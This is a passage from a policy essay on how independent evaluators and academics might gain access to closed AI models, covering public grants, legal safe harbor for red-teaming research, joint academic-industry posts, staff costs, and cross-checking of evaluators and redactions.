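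Public money would make evaluators and academics less dependent on companies for computing power and salaries. AISI's Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026 and had £27 million in total, or about £450,000 per project if divided evenly. A grant of that size could pay for the two eight-GPU machines that the largest Llama 3.1 model needs, with perhaps a year or two of salary left over. The fund is government-run, but its backers include OpenAI, so it isn't entirely free of company money. Funding also doesn't give researchers access to a closed model's internals unless the funder makes that access a condition of something the company wants.

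Some researchers worry more about being punished for testing a model than about getting access to it. A company's terms of service may forbid attempts to break its safeguards, and a researcher who tries anyway could lose their account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith. This would be a small burden for companies and would mostly help academics and independent researchers. But it would protect only those who already have access. Giving evaluators authority like that of bank supervisors would take a law requiring companies to give them access.

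Joint posts, in which a professor also works part-time at a company, are a quick way to give academics access to closed models. They also keep people teaching who might otherwise leave their universities. But they are a weak form of independent checking, because the company still employs the professor. A contract could help by guaranteeing the right to publish after a short, fixed delay, and by stopping the company from ending the post because of a result. Even then, someone without a company salary should do the final check on a safety claim.

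All these arrangements take up the time of company staff, who have to answer questions, prepare data and check drafts for secrets. The November assessment required about fifteen interviews and access to a large amount of internal data. A company could manage this a few times a year, but not for every university group that asked. An interface would take less staff time per group, since employees would have to set it up only once. For interviews and records, outsiders can probably expect, at best, a few evaluators working on behalf of everyone else.

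Someone would then have to check the evaluators. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes. A second team with the same access could repeat part of an assessment without knowing the first team's answer, so that readers could see how closely the two agreed.

The second team could also review the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes clear that METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out of its February report the non-public evidence it relied on. A government institute would be well suited to the job because it competes with nobody and already handles secrets. It could read the full version and report how many of the removed passages would have helped a competitor, without revealing their contents.
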